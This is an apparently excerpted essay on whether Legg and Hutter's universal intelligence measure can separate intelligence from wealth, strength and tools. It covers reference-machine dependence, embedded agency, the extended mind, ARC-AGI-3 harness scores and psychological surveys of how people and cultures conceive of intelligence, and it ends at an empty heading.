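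Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for a version of Υ with a slightly wider set of environments. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, given everything it has seen and the weights of all environments. No computer could run AIXI, but by definition it has the highest possible score if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. To prove this, they construct an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. They then choose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

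They also show that any policy a computer can follow gets close to the maximum score on some machine, even the policy of doing nothing. They use an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. An agent that gives this environment enough weight will stick to the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because while it follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world.

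The problem is worse for agents than for programs that predict a sequence. A prediction program finds out after each step whether it was right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine therefore adds only a constant number of errors, and that AIXI can have no such guarantee. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so a false belief about something it never tries can last forever.

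Legg and Hutter listed "objective" among the properties of their measure in 2007, but in 2015 Hutter and Leike called it "entirely subjective". *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) compares the policy to software and the reference machine to the interpreter that runs it, and concludes that no claim about the performance of the software alone can be objective. So although the policy is the only part of the agent that Υ scores, the score also depends on the reference machine.

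Hibbard shows that trying to solve the problem by giving all environments equal weight can make the measure useless. He considers finite environments that never return to the same state, which he argues is true of the physical universe, and gives all environments of the same size the same weight. Every agent then gets the same score, because for every environment that rewards an action, there is another that is identical up to that point but doesn't reward it. Agents therefore can't use the past to predict which actions will be rewarded. To rank agents, a measure has to favour some environments over others.

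Nobody has found a satisfactory way to rule out contrived machines, though Leike and Hutter agree that the ones in their proofs are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation doesn't converge. Accepting only machines that a short program can translate to and from a standard machine would still require someone to choose the standard machine. Requiring machines to be simple may not help much either. Leike and Hutter estimate that the complexity of the machine that favours a given policy grows with the complexity of that policy, and doing nothing is about as simple as a policy can be. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer, a condition that any class of good machines would have to meet, but it doesn't identify the class.

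Hibbard would write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers and arithmetic, and set a minimum program length so that a few tiny programs can't dominate the measure. He expects these environments to be more like the physical world. The change would bring the measure closer to what we normally mean by intelligence, but it would also give agents more credit for built-in assumptions that happen to suit our world. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this by including every computable environment.

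In practice the choice of reference machine may matter less than the proofs suggest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a test that runs agents in environments generated by random programs for one simple reference machine. The agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine didn't affect this pattern. It was the first and only machine they tried, and they took this as a sign that it wasn't specially suited to the test, while acknowledging that it is a single data point. They also acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct, and they judged the scores sensible because they matched a ranking the researchers already had in mind.

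## Where does the agent end if it has a body, tools or a budget?

Turner's reply to Aird depends on separating the agent from its environment and counting money and muscles as part of the environment. This is easy to accept for money, but Aird answered that it seemed natural to him to call charisma and physical strength properties of a person, and that these also help in a wide range of environments. He allowed that we could count strength as part of the environment and reasoning as part of the agent, and that this might be useful for modelling an AI, but he didn't think it was obvious for humans. Unless the mind is non-physical, as dualists believe, a person's strength and reasoning are both properties of the same body.

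Turner partly agreed, conceding that the boundary, like many other things, gets fuzzier for an embedded agent (one that is part of the world it acts on). He still thought that Legg and Hutter's mathematics deals with strength correctly. It does once somebody has decided what counts as the agent, which the equation doesn't determine.

### One controller, two robots

Suppose an engineer installs the same control program, P, in two robots that differ only in their arms. The weak robot can move 20 kg and the strong one 100 kg. Each robot has to get out of three rooms, and getting out of a room earns a reward of 1. In each room, one of several crates hides the exit. The crates weigh 10 kg in the first room, 50 kg in the second and 90 kg in the third. P picks the right crate 80% of the time. A better program, Q, always picks the right crate.

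If the agent is the whole robot, its score is its average reward over the three rooms. If the agent is only the controller, the arm belongs to the environment. That gives six environments, one for each combination of room and arm, and we score every copy of a program on all six.

| | Whole robot, weak arm | Whole robot, strong arm | Controller only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
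| Program Q | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The two copies of P get the same score when scored as controllers, but the strong robot running P scores three times as much as the weak robot running P. The strong robot running P also beats the weak robot running Q, by 0.80 to 0.33, although Q never makes a mistake. Aird objected to the same kind of result, but with money rather than physical strength raising the score.

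Both ways of scoring fit the formal measure. Legg and Hutter stress that their framework describes only the roles of agent and environment and leaves open how either works. If the agent is the controller, an action might be "push", and the arm determines what happens next. If the agent is the whole robot, an action might be "push with 100 kg of force", which the weak robot can never produce, so strength affects the policy. Turner's claim that strength doesn't count therefore holds only if the agent sends instructions to a body but doesn't include it.

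Legg and Hutter's example of a human pushing buttons on a keyboard puts the boundary between agent and environment at the fingertips. Almost anyone can press a key, and pressing it harder doesn't change the symbol. Speed makes no difference either, because the environment waits for the agent to act. The keyboard removes strength from the comparison, but it doesn't remove things that could affect which key the person chooses, such as a calculator, a library or paid staff.

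Legg and Hutter also choose the boundary partly for convenience. They observe that the pain of touching something hot arises inside a person, so perhaps reward should belong to the agent. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, but for simplicity they make it part of the environment. For a human, this puts some of the nervous system in the environment, so the formal boundary doesn't match the edge of the body or even of the brain.

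### Agents that are part of their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Because he is outside the game, he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined inputs or outputs, she is smaller than her world, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

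"Embedded Agency" contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. The agent in Legg and Hutter's equation is like Alexei because it is separate from its environment, while the person in Aird's example is like Emmy. That person's muscles and brain are both made of cells, and how he spends his money can change either.

Removing the muscles wouldn't completely settle where the agent ends. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two copies of an agent, Emmy, that run the same code and have had the same experiences. Each might think she controls the actions of both copies or only her own, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself. So the boundary can be unclear even for a program, which has no physical strength.

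They also show that an agent needs some such boundary in order to choose well. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. A standard way to evaluate an action is to ask how probable each outcome is given that action, which means dividing by the probability of the action:

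P(outcome | takes $5) = P(outcome and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

The agent can't compare its options, because it treats its own choice as another fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that, if it has long enough to search for proofs, takes $5 instead of $10 because it proves that taking the $10 would get it nothing. Its conclusion is logically correct, since in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't in fact take the $10.

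In the billion-dollar case, to say that money improves the results of Aird's choices but not the choices themselves is to assume that we can separate the chooser from the circumstances.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring gave up the separation between agent and environment in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), they were trying to replace the unrealistic assumptions behind the ideal agent AIXI, which has a perfect memory and vast computing resources and can't modify itself.

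Hibbard explains their framework in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). At each step the environment may produce a new agent, including its program and the hardware that runs it. A history is therefore a sequence of agents, and a utility function assigns a value to each history. The symbol ρ (rho) stands for the probability that a history leads to a particular next agent. To evaluate an agent, we average utility over what the environment might turn it into, giving later steps less weight.

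In this framework, if Aird spends his money on a course and reasons better afterwards, the world has produced a new agent. This seems closer to ordinary speech than Υ, which gives him no credit for the course. But the world has also produced a new agent if he spends the money on a gym and gets stronger, so the framework doesn't distinguish a gain in intelligence from a gain in strength.

Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which is in effect the universe we live in. Hibbard concludes that their framework can't be the basis of a solution, because it makes no assumptions about how agents observe their environment. In the framework's most extreme version, an agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that this version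 seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

Wyeth and Hutter try a smaller change. They call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it believes that it interacts with its environment from outside and that nothing there can overwrite its policy. They define a variant, joint AIXI, that expects the same rules to explain its actions and its perceptions. Each action then counts as evidence about its world, so theories that predicted the action gain weight.

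Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea mathematically in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals the number it chose. However long the game lasts, ordinary AIXI assigns at least some fixed positive probability to the rewards matching the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for joint AIXI, this probability falls to zero along some sequence of actions.

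The result is weaker than it sounds, because it lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that they always add up to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. But Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to model the agent separately from its environment. People and robots aren't separate from their environments, but assuming that they are makes the mathematics much easier. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another embedded version, reflective AIXI, but it has unlimited computing power, so it can't help with an agent on a budget.

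Bennett, in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to separating software from hardware. He calls the separation computational dualism and compares it to Descartes' theory that a non-physical mind acts on the body through the pineal gland, with software as the mind and hardware as the body. His argument against scoring software apart from its interpreter rules out the "controller only" column in the robot example.

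Bennett sees little point in distinguishing the agent from its environment, since thinking is just a change in the environment's state. He describes a system by a finite vocabulary of facts about one part of the world, such as everything that can be true of a particular computer. The upper limit on intelligence then depends on the vocabulary as well as the policy, so the body matters. But he measures how efficiently a system generalises from examples, not how much it gets done. Moving a 90 kg crate wouldn't count as intelligence by itself, and a stronger arm would help only if it made more general policies possible.

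*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) also finds a "shadow" of dualism in intelligence research and calls the distinction between brain and body inconsistent. It proposes identifying intelligence with computation, whether digital, analog or quantum. On this view, a robot's arm would presumably count to the extent that it computes something, but not for its lifting power. This is a natural way to exclude muscles without assuming that minds are non-physical, but it may not exclude wealth, because money can buy computation.

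### When money buys thinking

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some thinking happens outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas a woman named Inga remembers it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. Bennett cites them when he says that a person who solves a maths problem with pen and paper is thinking with the pen and paper.

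If Otto's notebook is part of Otto, he made himself smarter, or at least less forgetful, by buying it. A billion dollars could buy far more aids of this kind. Suppose Aird is at Legg and Hutter's keyboard, guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two biased coins. He hires statisticians to study every result and tell him which key to press. If the agent is Aird, his score on Υ stays the same, because their advice is part of what he observes. The score goes up if the agent is whatever determines the next key, because that includes the statisticians.

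Clark and Chalmers's conditions might exclude the statisticians. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without thinking, whereas employees aren't always available, may disagree with each other and can resign. But these are differences of degree, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why another person couldn't be part of someone's mind in the same way, so an adviser who was always available and always believed might qualify.

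Computing power is even harder to exclude. Suppose two computers run the same chess program with one minute for each move. The faster one looks further ahead and therefore plays different moves, so the two count as different policies under the formal measure. Processors that help determine the next action are part of the agent, while dollars in a bank account are part of the environment. A company can therefore raise its program's score by renting more processors, but not by just holding the money.

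Ned Block's gigantic look-up table is the extreme case of thinking done elsewhere, because somebody must have worked out every entry in advance. If there are ten possible perceptions each turn, the table needs about 10^50 entries for the fiftieth turn alone, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Legg and Hutter agree that no one could build such a machine, but they wouldn't rate it as less intelligent for its "absurdly inefficient" method.

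Legg and Hutter mention a proposal by David Dowe that would exclude the table from the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. Dowe would also require the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject, and a table isn't compressed. They add no such requirement to their own definition. Bennett disagrees with them, arguing that intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns what caused the examples, whereas a table can predict accurately because it already contains every example.

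Legg and Hutter's position is consistent, but it makes the boundary between agent and environment very important. If it doesn't matter how the agent arrives at its actions, it also doesn't matter whether it has paid someone else to work them out. The only way to avoid counting the hired statisticians' ability as the agent's intelligence is then to draw the boundary so that they are part of the environment.

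### Should intelligence be relative to resources?

Some definitions of intelligence mention resources explicitly. Legg and Hutter quote Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals, and Pei Wang, who defines it as the ability of an information-processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter consider these references to resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a definition needn't mention limits on computing resources if those limits are an unavoidable part of reality. But if someone could avoid them by discovering a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

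They also argue that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They object similarly to W. D. Smith's formal definition, which uses only problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly. They suggest that if a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems, those agents would be more intelligent.

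Legg and Hutter think efficiency is important, but they treat "efficiency of intelligence", meaning intelligence per unit of computation, as separate from intelligence itself. Their measure still reflects one kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns from fewer observations starts collecting rewards sooner and so scores higher.

Wang makes limited resources part of the definition of intelligence. An agent with complete knowledge and unlimited time could try everything or look up the answer, so it would not need to adapt in his sense. Block's table never lacks an answer, so it doesn't meet Wang's definition, though it meets Legg and Hutter's if it performs well enough.

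In *What is Intelligence?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser suggests defining intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used, an idea he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it efficient cross-domain optimization. "Optimization power" is Muehlhauser's name for Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence. To show why resources matter, he imagines two agents that are about equally good at getting what they want, although the second needs far more resources. The first seems to be doing it more intelligently.

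This definition accounts for money directly, but it conflicts with Legg and Hutter's rat example. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and a rat's about 2. If the resource is brain tissue and both perform equally well, dividing by brain weight makes the rat 700 times as intelligent. Muehlhauser admits that his definition is still vague, and in a note he suggests a penalty for resource use, which could be less severe than division.

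The rat example is convincing, but it doesn't show that resources never matter. Suppose the rat performs at a human level because a team of people whispers the answers to it. Hardly anyone would call the rat clever. When we judge an animal's intelligence, we discount help from advisers but not the use of its own brain. Dividing by the resources an agent uses therefore doesn't remove the boundary problem. We first have to decide which resources are part of the agent, and a brain could be counted either as part of it or as a resource it uses.

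François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, instead defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it started out knowing), its experience, and how different the new tasks are from those it has practised. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, which is the billion-dollar objection applied to machines. But his definition discounts only knowledge and practice, so it wouldn't discount a strong arm or a large amount of computation unless someone added them.

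### Does the harness belong to the agent?

Chollet also co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests for AI. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to discover both the rules and the goal.

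The score depends on how many actions the system needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the number of human actions divided by the number of AI actions, then squared, with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so the AI can reason between actions without lowering its score, just as a person at Legg and Hutter's keyboard can think for as long as they like.

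However, computation costs money, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task. It describes true intelligence as solving problems efficiently as well as solving them. The plot shows the trade-off between performance and cost without having to choose a single number to divide the score by.

ARC Prize still has to decide what it is testing, because a language model can't play a game by itself. It needs a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember from one move to the next. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between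 requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores are also from different settings for how much the model reasons. The difference between the harnesses is clearer when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
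| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The Provider Adapter adds between 36 and 60 percentage points, and the runs that use it are cheaper. With the Standard harness, higher-scoring runs also cost less, because the model solves the games in fewer moves when it reasons more. So the better results here come from letting the model keep more of what it has already worked out, not from a bigger budget. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two figures at the end of October, and noted that OpenAI's announcement had highlighted the higher one.

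The choice of harness can also change which model scores higher. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the official ARC-AGI-3 ranking with 30.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI ran Sol with settings that kept its reasoning and summarised older material, the model scored 38.3%. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup around a model as well as the model itself.

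Chollet responded by ruling out any harness that developers had built specially for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark or that contained knowledge about its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different companies' models might then run under different settings, but found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are public.

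Under the formal measure, the harness is part of the agent, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move follows a different policy from one that keeps it. The model can't be scored alone, since the Standard harness is a harness too. Astra is a different agent with each harness, so 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct scores.

To judge how intelligent Astra is in the ordinary sense, it is better to ask who did the thinking. The Provider Adapter gives Astra its own earlier reasoning, much as Otto's notebook gives Otto what he wrote in it. A person who lost most of their train of thought after every move would also do badly at these games, and we wouldn't conclude that they were unintelligent. So it seems fair to credit Astra with the higher score, although comparing it with another company's model is fair only if that model has an equally good memory.

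A harness that engineers build for a particular game is more like the hired statisticians. ARC Prize kept such harnesses out of its official ranking because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had designed a system for the task. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategies helped only in the kind of game the engineers had in mind, so they would add about as little to Legg and Hutter's sum as Deep Blue's skill at chess.

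## Do people share an intuitive notion of intelligence?

People seem to share an intuitive notion of intelligence that excludes wealth and physical strength, but they seem to disagree about whether it includes charisma, social skill or knowledge. The low-risk argument depends on such a shared notion. Aird offered no evidence that it exists, but psychologists have collected some for other reasons.

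Legg and Hutter hold much the same view as Aird. Their longer paper opens with the examples of a friend who got an A in a calculus test and a cat that has learnt to hide when someone says "vet". They write that we easily call both intelligent and struggle only when we try to say precisely what we mean. Then we have to decide how much intelligence depends on learning quickly, knowing a lot, using language, reasoning abstractly or being creative.

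So people might agree about cases without agreeing on a definition, and they might agree about only some cases. People who argue over whether a tomato is a fruit still agree that a brick isn't. For money and physical strength, the low-risk argument requires only that people agree about what is clearly outside the concept of intelligence, but for charisma, which Aird himself thought might be partly a matter of intelligence, it requires them to draw the boundary in the same place.

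### Do experts agree?

Legg and Hutter think that experts broadly agree on what intelligence is and how to measure it. Most of their evidence is about measurement. Standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, a person's scores are stable over time, and the scores predict academic performance. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that experts still dispute whether the tests capture all of intelligence or only a part or type of it.

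Arthur Jensen, one of the psychologists in their collection, rejected the concept of intelligence because there was no consensus on it and nobody could measure it directly, according to James Flynn in *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), a discussion with Richard Haier and Robert Sternberg. Flynn thinks this was a mistake and that we have to define intelligence on two levels. Scientific theories need a measured quantity so that researchers can check whether IQ scores predict outcomes such as success at school.

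Psychologists have twice asked a panel of experts what intelligence is. According to a reference article from EBSCO, the first panel, in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 1921, had 14 experts, and the second, in a book that Sternberg and Douglas Detterman edited in 1986, had 24. *Human Abilities*, by Sternberg and Kaufman, reports that both panels emphasised the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment. The second panel added metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking, though *Human Abilities* notes that Aristotle had already connected intelligence with knowing oneself.

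This agreement is real but very general. Vicky Chung, who reviews both panels in *Taiwanese-Chinese Immigrants' Conceptions of Intelligence* (2009), remarks that learning and adaptation are elusive too, so naming them does little to define intelligence. The agreement also doesn't settle the billion-dollar case, because money helps people adapt to their environment too, for example by letting them buy a warmer house. The experts who mentioned adaptation without restriction probably thought it too obvious to add that they didn't mean adaptation of this kind.

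They did disagree about less obvious cases. Some of the 1921 definitions covered only knowledge and thinking, while others included qualities such as perseverance, which EBSCO's article calls non-intellectual. Perseverance, like money, helps with almost any goal, but whether perseverance is part of intelligence is much harder to say.

In *Intelligence From the Standpoint of a (Pragmatic) Behaviorist* (1994), Lloyd Humphreys defines intelligence as the size of a person's intellectual repertoire at a particular time, and "intellectual" as whatever researchers in the field agree to call intellectual. This in effect builds Aird's premise into the definition, with researchers in place of ordinary readers. The definition excludes wealth as long as no researcher would call it intellectual, but whether perseverance counts remains as unsettled as it was in 1921.

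### What do other people have in mind?

Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein asked people outside psychology in 1981. They first collected lists of intelligent and unintelligent behaviours from members of the public. Experts and laypersons then rated how characteristic each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person, and how important it was in defining intelligence. The two groups gave surprisingly similar answers. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to rate alike, and found three groups among the laypersons' ratings:

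- practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem
- verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well
- social competence, such as accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes

Sternberg describes that study and a larger one of his own in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985). For his own study, 97 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics and 17 residents of New Haven listed behaviours characteristic of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. He kept every behaviour that at least two people had listed, which left 156 from the residents alone. Another 285 professors and 30 residents rated how characteristic the behaviours were, from 1 to 9. Then 40 Yale students sorted the 40 behaviours that residents had rated most characteristic of intelligence into piles, grouping those they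 thought likely to occur together in a person.

None of the behaviours in the published sorting results mentions money or physical strength. The only one that mentions the body is knowing one's own physical and intellectual limitations and acting within them, which a weak person can do as well as a strong one. The list does include knowledge, such as having "a huge store of information", knowing what is going on in the world and being able to converse on almost any topic.

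The list also includes a tendency to "see attainable goals and accomplish them", which is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition. So ordinary people associate intelligence with achieving goals, but only as one feature among dozens. A sudden gift of money wouldn't change most of the others, such as a good vocabulary or a logical mind.

Sternberg measured how much the raters agreed by comparing the average ratings from two halves of each group. For intelligence, the reliability was 0.93 among the residents and between 0.84 and 0.94 among the professors, where 1 would be perfect. Individuals could still have disagreed a lot, because by the standard formula a panel of 30 people can reach 0.93 even if the ratings of any two of them correlate at only about 0.3. Also, every behaviour on the list was one that people had already connected with intelligence, creativity or wisdom, so the raters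 were agreeing about how characteristic plausible behaviours are and never had the chance to reject an implausible one, such as being rich.

Among the residents, ratings of how intelligent a behaviour was correlated at 0.75 with ratings of how wise it was, but at only 0.33 with ratings of how creative it was. They mostly distinguished creativity from intelligence, although Legg and Hutter mention creativity as possibly central to intelligence.

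The results fit a theory that Ulric Neisser proposed in 1979. As Chung explains it, Neisser thought that people are intelligent to the degree that they resemble a prototype, our picture of a typical intelligent person, and that no single attribute is necessary or sufficient. If he is right, the concept has clear central cases but no exact boundary. Aird's billion dollars would hardly make him resemble the prototype more, since he would reason and talk as he did the day before. At most, the money would help him accomplish goals. Lessons in public speaking would bring him closer to the prototype on several features, but there is no definite answer to whether they would make him more intelligent.

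### Does the absence of money prove anything?

People don't normally list what a concept excludes. If somebody asked us to describe a good cook, we wouldn't mention that cooks needn't be tall. Sternberg also asked for behaviours, and owning a fortune isn't a behaviour, so his instructions may have kept wealth off the list whatever people thought. They are less likely to have kept strength off, since lifting heavy things is a behaviour.

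Better evidence comes from Taiwan, where people were asked a more open question. For *Taiwanese Chinese People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1997), Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg asked people to describe an intelligent person, then asked others to rate how frequent or how important the resulting attributes were. Chung reprints the questionnaire, which lists 120 attributes. Several are social advantages, such as having more friends and a higher social status than others, so people evidently felt free to name things a person has as well as behaviours. But the list does not include wealth or physical strength.

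| | Sternberg: behaviours US residents rated most characteristic | Yang and Sternberg: attributes from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Absent | Absent, though one item mentions fulfilling material desires |
| Physical strength | Absent | Absent |
| Knowledge | A huge store of information | More knowledge than others |
| Social skill | Listening to all sides of an issue | Understanding others' feelings, building a network, leadership |
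| Friends and being liked | Absent | Both present |
| Social status | Absent | Higher than others' |

The columns aren't quite comparable, since the American one covers only the highest-rated behaviours and the Taiwanese one covers the whole questionnaire. The Taiwanese list also has an item about making good use of all kinds of resources, which matches the distinction Aird wanted between intelligence and the resources an intelligent person uses.

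There is also some direct evidence. In Patel's story, asking whether Donald Trump was the most intelligent person in the world worked as an objection only because both people assumed the answer was no. The online chapter about Bill Gates's ten billion dollars relies on readers reacting the same way. These are only a few people, most of them already interested in definitions of intelligence, but they did consider the specific case of wealth. The method from Sternberg's last experiment could present that case to many more people. Participants read imaginary letters of recommendation, built from the listed behaviours, and rated how intelligent the person described was. Using two letters that differed only in the person's inheritance would test Aird's premise directly.

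### Is the notion the same everywhere?

Sternberg warned in 1985 that the consensus he had found was limited to one culture. In *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective* (2019), he surveys the research again and concludes that people around the world share some core views, including that intelligence involves cognitive and social-emotional competence, but that conceptions of intelligence also differ between cultures.

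Cultures differ mostly in how much they count social and moral qualities as intelligence. Yang and Sternberg found five factors in their frequency ratings. Three were general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence (roughly, understanding other people) and intrapersonal intelligence (roughly, understanding oneself). The other two were about when to show one's intelligence and when to hide it. Chung connects some of the attributes with Confucian thought, in which a clever person without benevolence falls short of the ideal, and others with Taoism, which values modesty and distrusts conventional cleverness.

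Chung gave the same questionnaire to 340 Taiwanese immigrants in and around Vancouver. About half rated how often an intelligent person shows each attribute, and the rest rated how important each attribute was to their idea of an intelligent person. In one analysis of the importance ratings, having a higher social status than others was grouped with getting good grades and answering questions quickly. In another, working hard was grouped with willingness to help others. In the Confucian texts that Chung quotes, a person who makes enough effort becomes intelligent, whereas Cyril Burt wanted to exclude how hard a child works from the definition of intelligence.

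These groupings show which attributes people rated alike, not which ones they rated highly. An attribute's inclusion in the questionnaire also doesn't prove that people consider it part of intelligence. The 120 attributes include worrying easily, being lonely and becoming a target of jealousy, because the people who supplied them were describing what intelligent people are like, including what tends to happen to them. Having many friends may likewise be on the list as a result of being good with people.

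Chung discusses a Chinese word for "intelligent", *cong-ming*, that alludes to physical abilities, but these are ways of taking in information. The first character suggests acute hearing, and the second suggests brightness and clear eyesight. Chung explains the word as listening carefully and observing closely.

Elena Grigorenko and colleagues studied what the Luo people in Kenya mean by intelligence. Luo speakers express it mainly with four words, *rieko*, *luoro*, *paro* and *winjo*, which seem to cover two broad kinds of competence, one cognitive and one social and emotional. When people in the community rated children on these four qualities, only the ratings for *rieko* correlated with scores on Western ability tests. According to Chung, the Luo conception somewhat resembles the Western one but puts more weight on practical skills and on getting along in the community. A Luo speaker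 and an American could therefore disagree about which of two children is more intelligent, even if neither counts wealth as intelligence.

Knowledge varies in a similar way. In *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (2001), Sternberg reports testing 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the villagers consider important for adapting to their environment. Western intelligence tests also include knowledge, but of other things. Testing people on the US presidents' dates, Aird's example, would be as strange in that village as testing them on local herbs would be in New Haven. Both places seem to count some knowledge towards intelligence, but they differ over which knowledge counts.

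The differences can also appear within one country. Chung describes a study in which Lynn Okagaki and Sternberg asked parents in the United States what makes a first-grader intelligent. Parents who had immigrated from Cambodia, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam rated motivation, social skills and practical school skills above problem-solving, verbal and creative ability, while Anglo-American parents did the reverse.

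### Rich people as examples of intelligence

Delroy Paulhus and colleagues asked North American college students to name a famous person who was an ideal example of intelligence. Chung reports that the most common answers included Einstein, Newton, Shakespeare, Mozart, the US president and Oprah Winfrey. The popular answers stayed much the same over 16 years, and the researchers sorted them into scientific, artistic, entrepreneurial (such as Bill Gates), communicative and moral intelligence.

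Winfrey and Gates are billionaires, and the president has more power than almost anyone, so the students may have counted wealth and power as intelligence. But Winfrey and Gates built their own businesses, so their fortunes are evidence of ability in a way that a gift wouldn't be. The students may therefore have treated wealth only as a sign of intelligence, as a doctor treats a fever as a sign of infection. Paulhus didn't ask about anyone who had merely been lucky, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

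Charisma is a less clear case, because people seem to differ about whether it is part of intelligence or only a sign of it. The social competence that Americans described in 1981 consisted of behaviours such as admitting mistakes and accepting other people, which don't require charm. The Taiwanese list, however, includes earning others' affection easily, being well liked and having a sense of humour. Even in New Haven, Sternberg's results depended on which social skill he measured. He asked 30 adults to describe themselves and calculated how closely each description matched the residents' ideal of an intelligent person. The match correlated at 0.48 with a standard non-verbal intelligence test and at 0.43 with a test of social insight, but at about zero with another test of social intelligence.

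The low-risk argument is therefore weaker for charisma than for money. If readers of a broad definition fall back on what they already mean by "intelligence", as Aird expects, nearly all of them will leave out the billion dollars. But if two readers are told that a politician has become more intelligent, one could picture better judgement and the other a warmer manner with voters.

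## Do readers follow a definition or what they already mean?

People often keep their existing meaning of a familiar word even when a definition conflicts with it. They do so less reliably when a case is unfamiliar or when something official depends on the exact wording. The evidence comes from experiments about furniture, pets and numbers, and from a criminal case about chemicals. None of it involves intelligence, so it only indirectly supports Aird's expectation that readers of Legg and Hutter's definition will still not count wealth as intelligence.

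### Is a car seat furniture?

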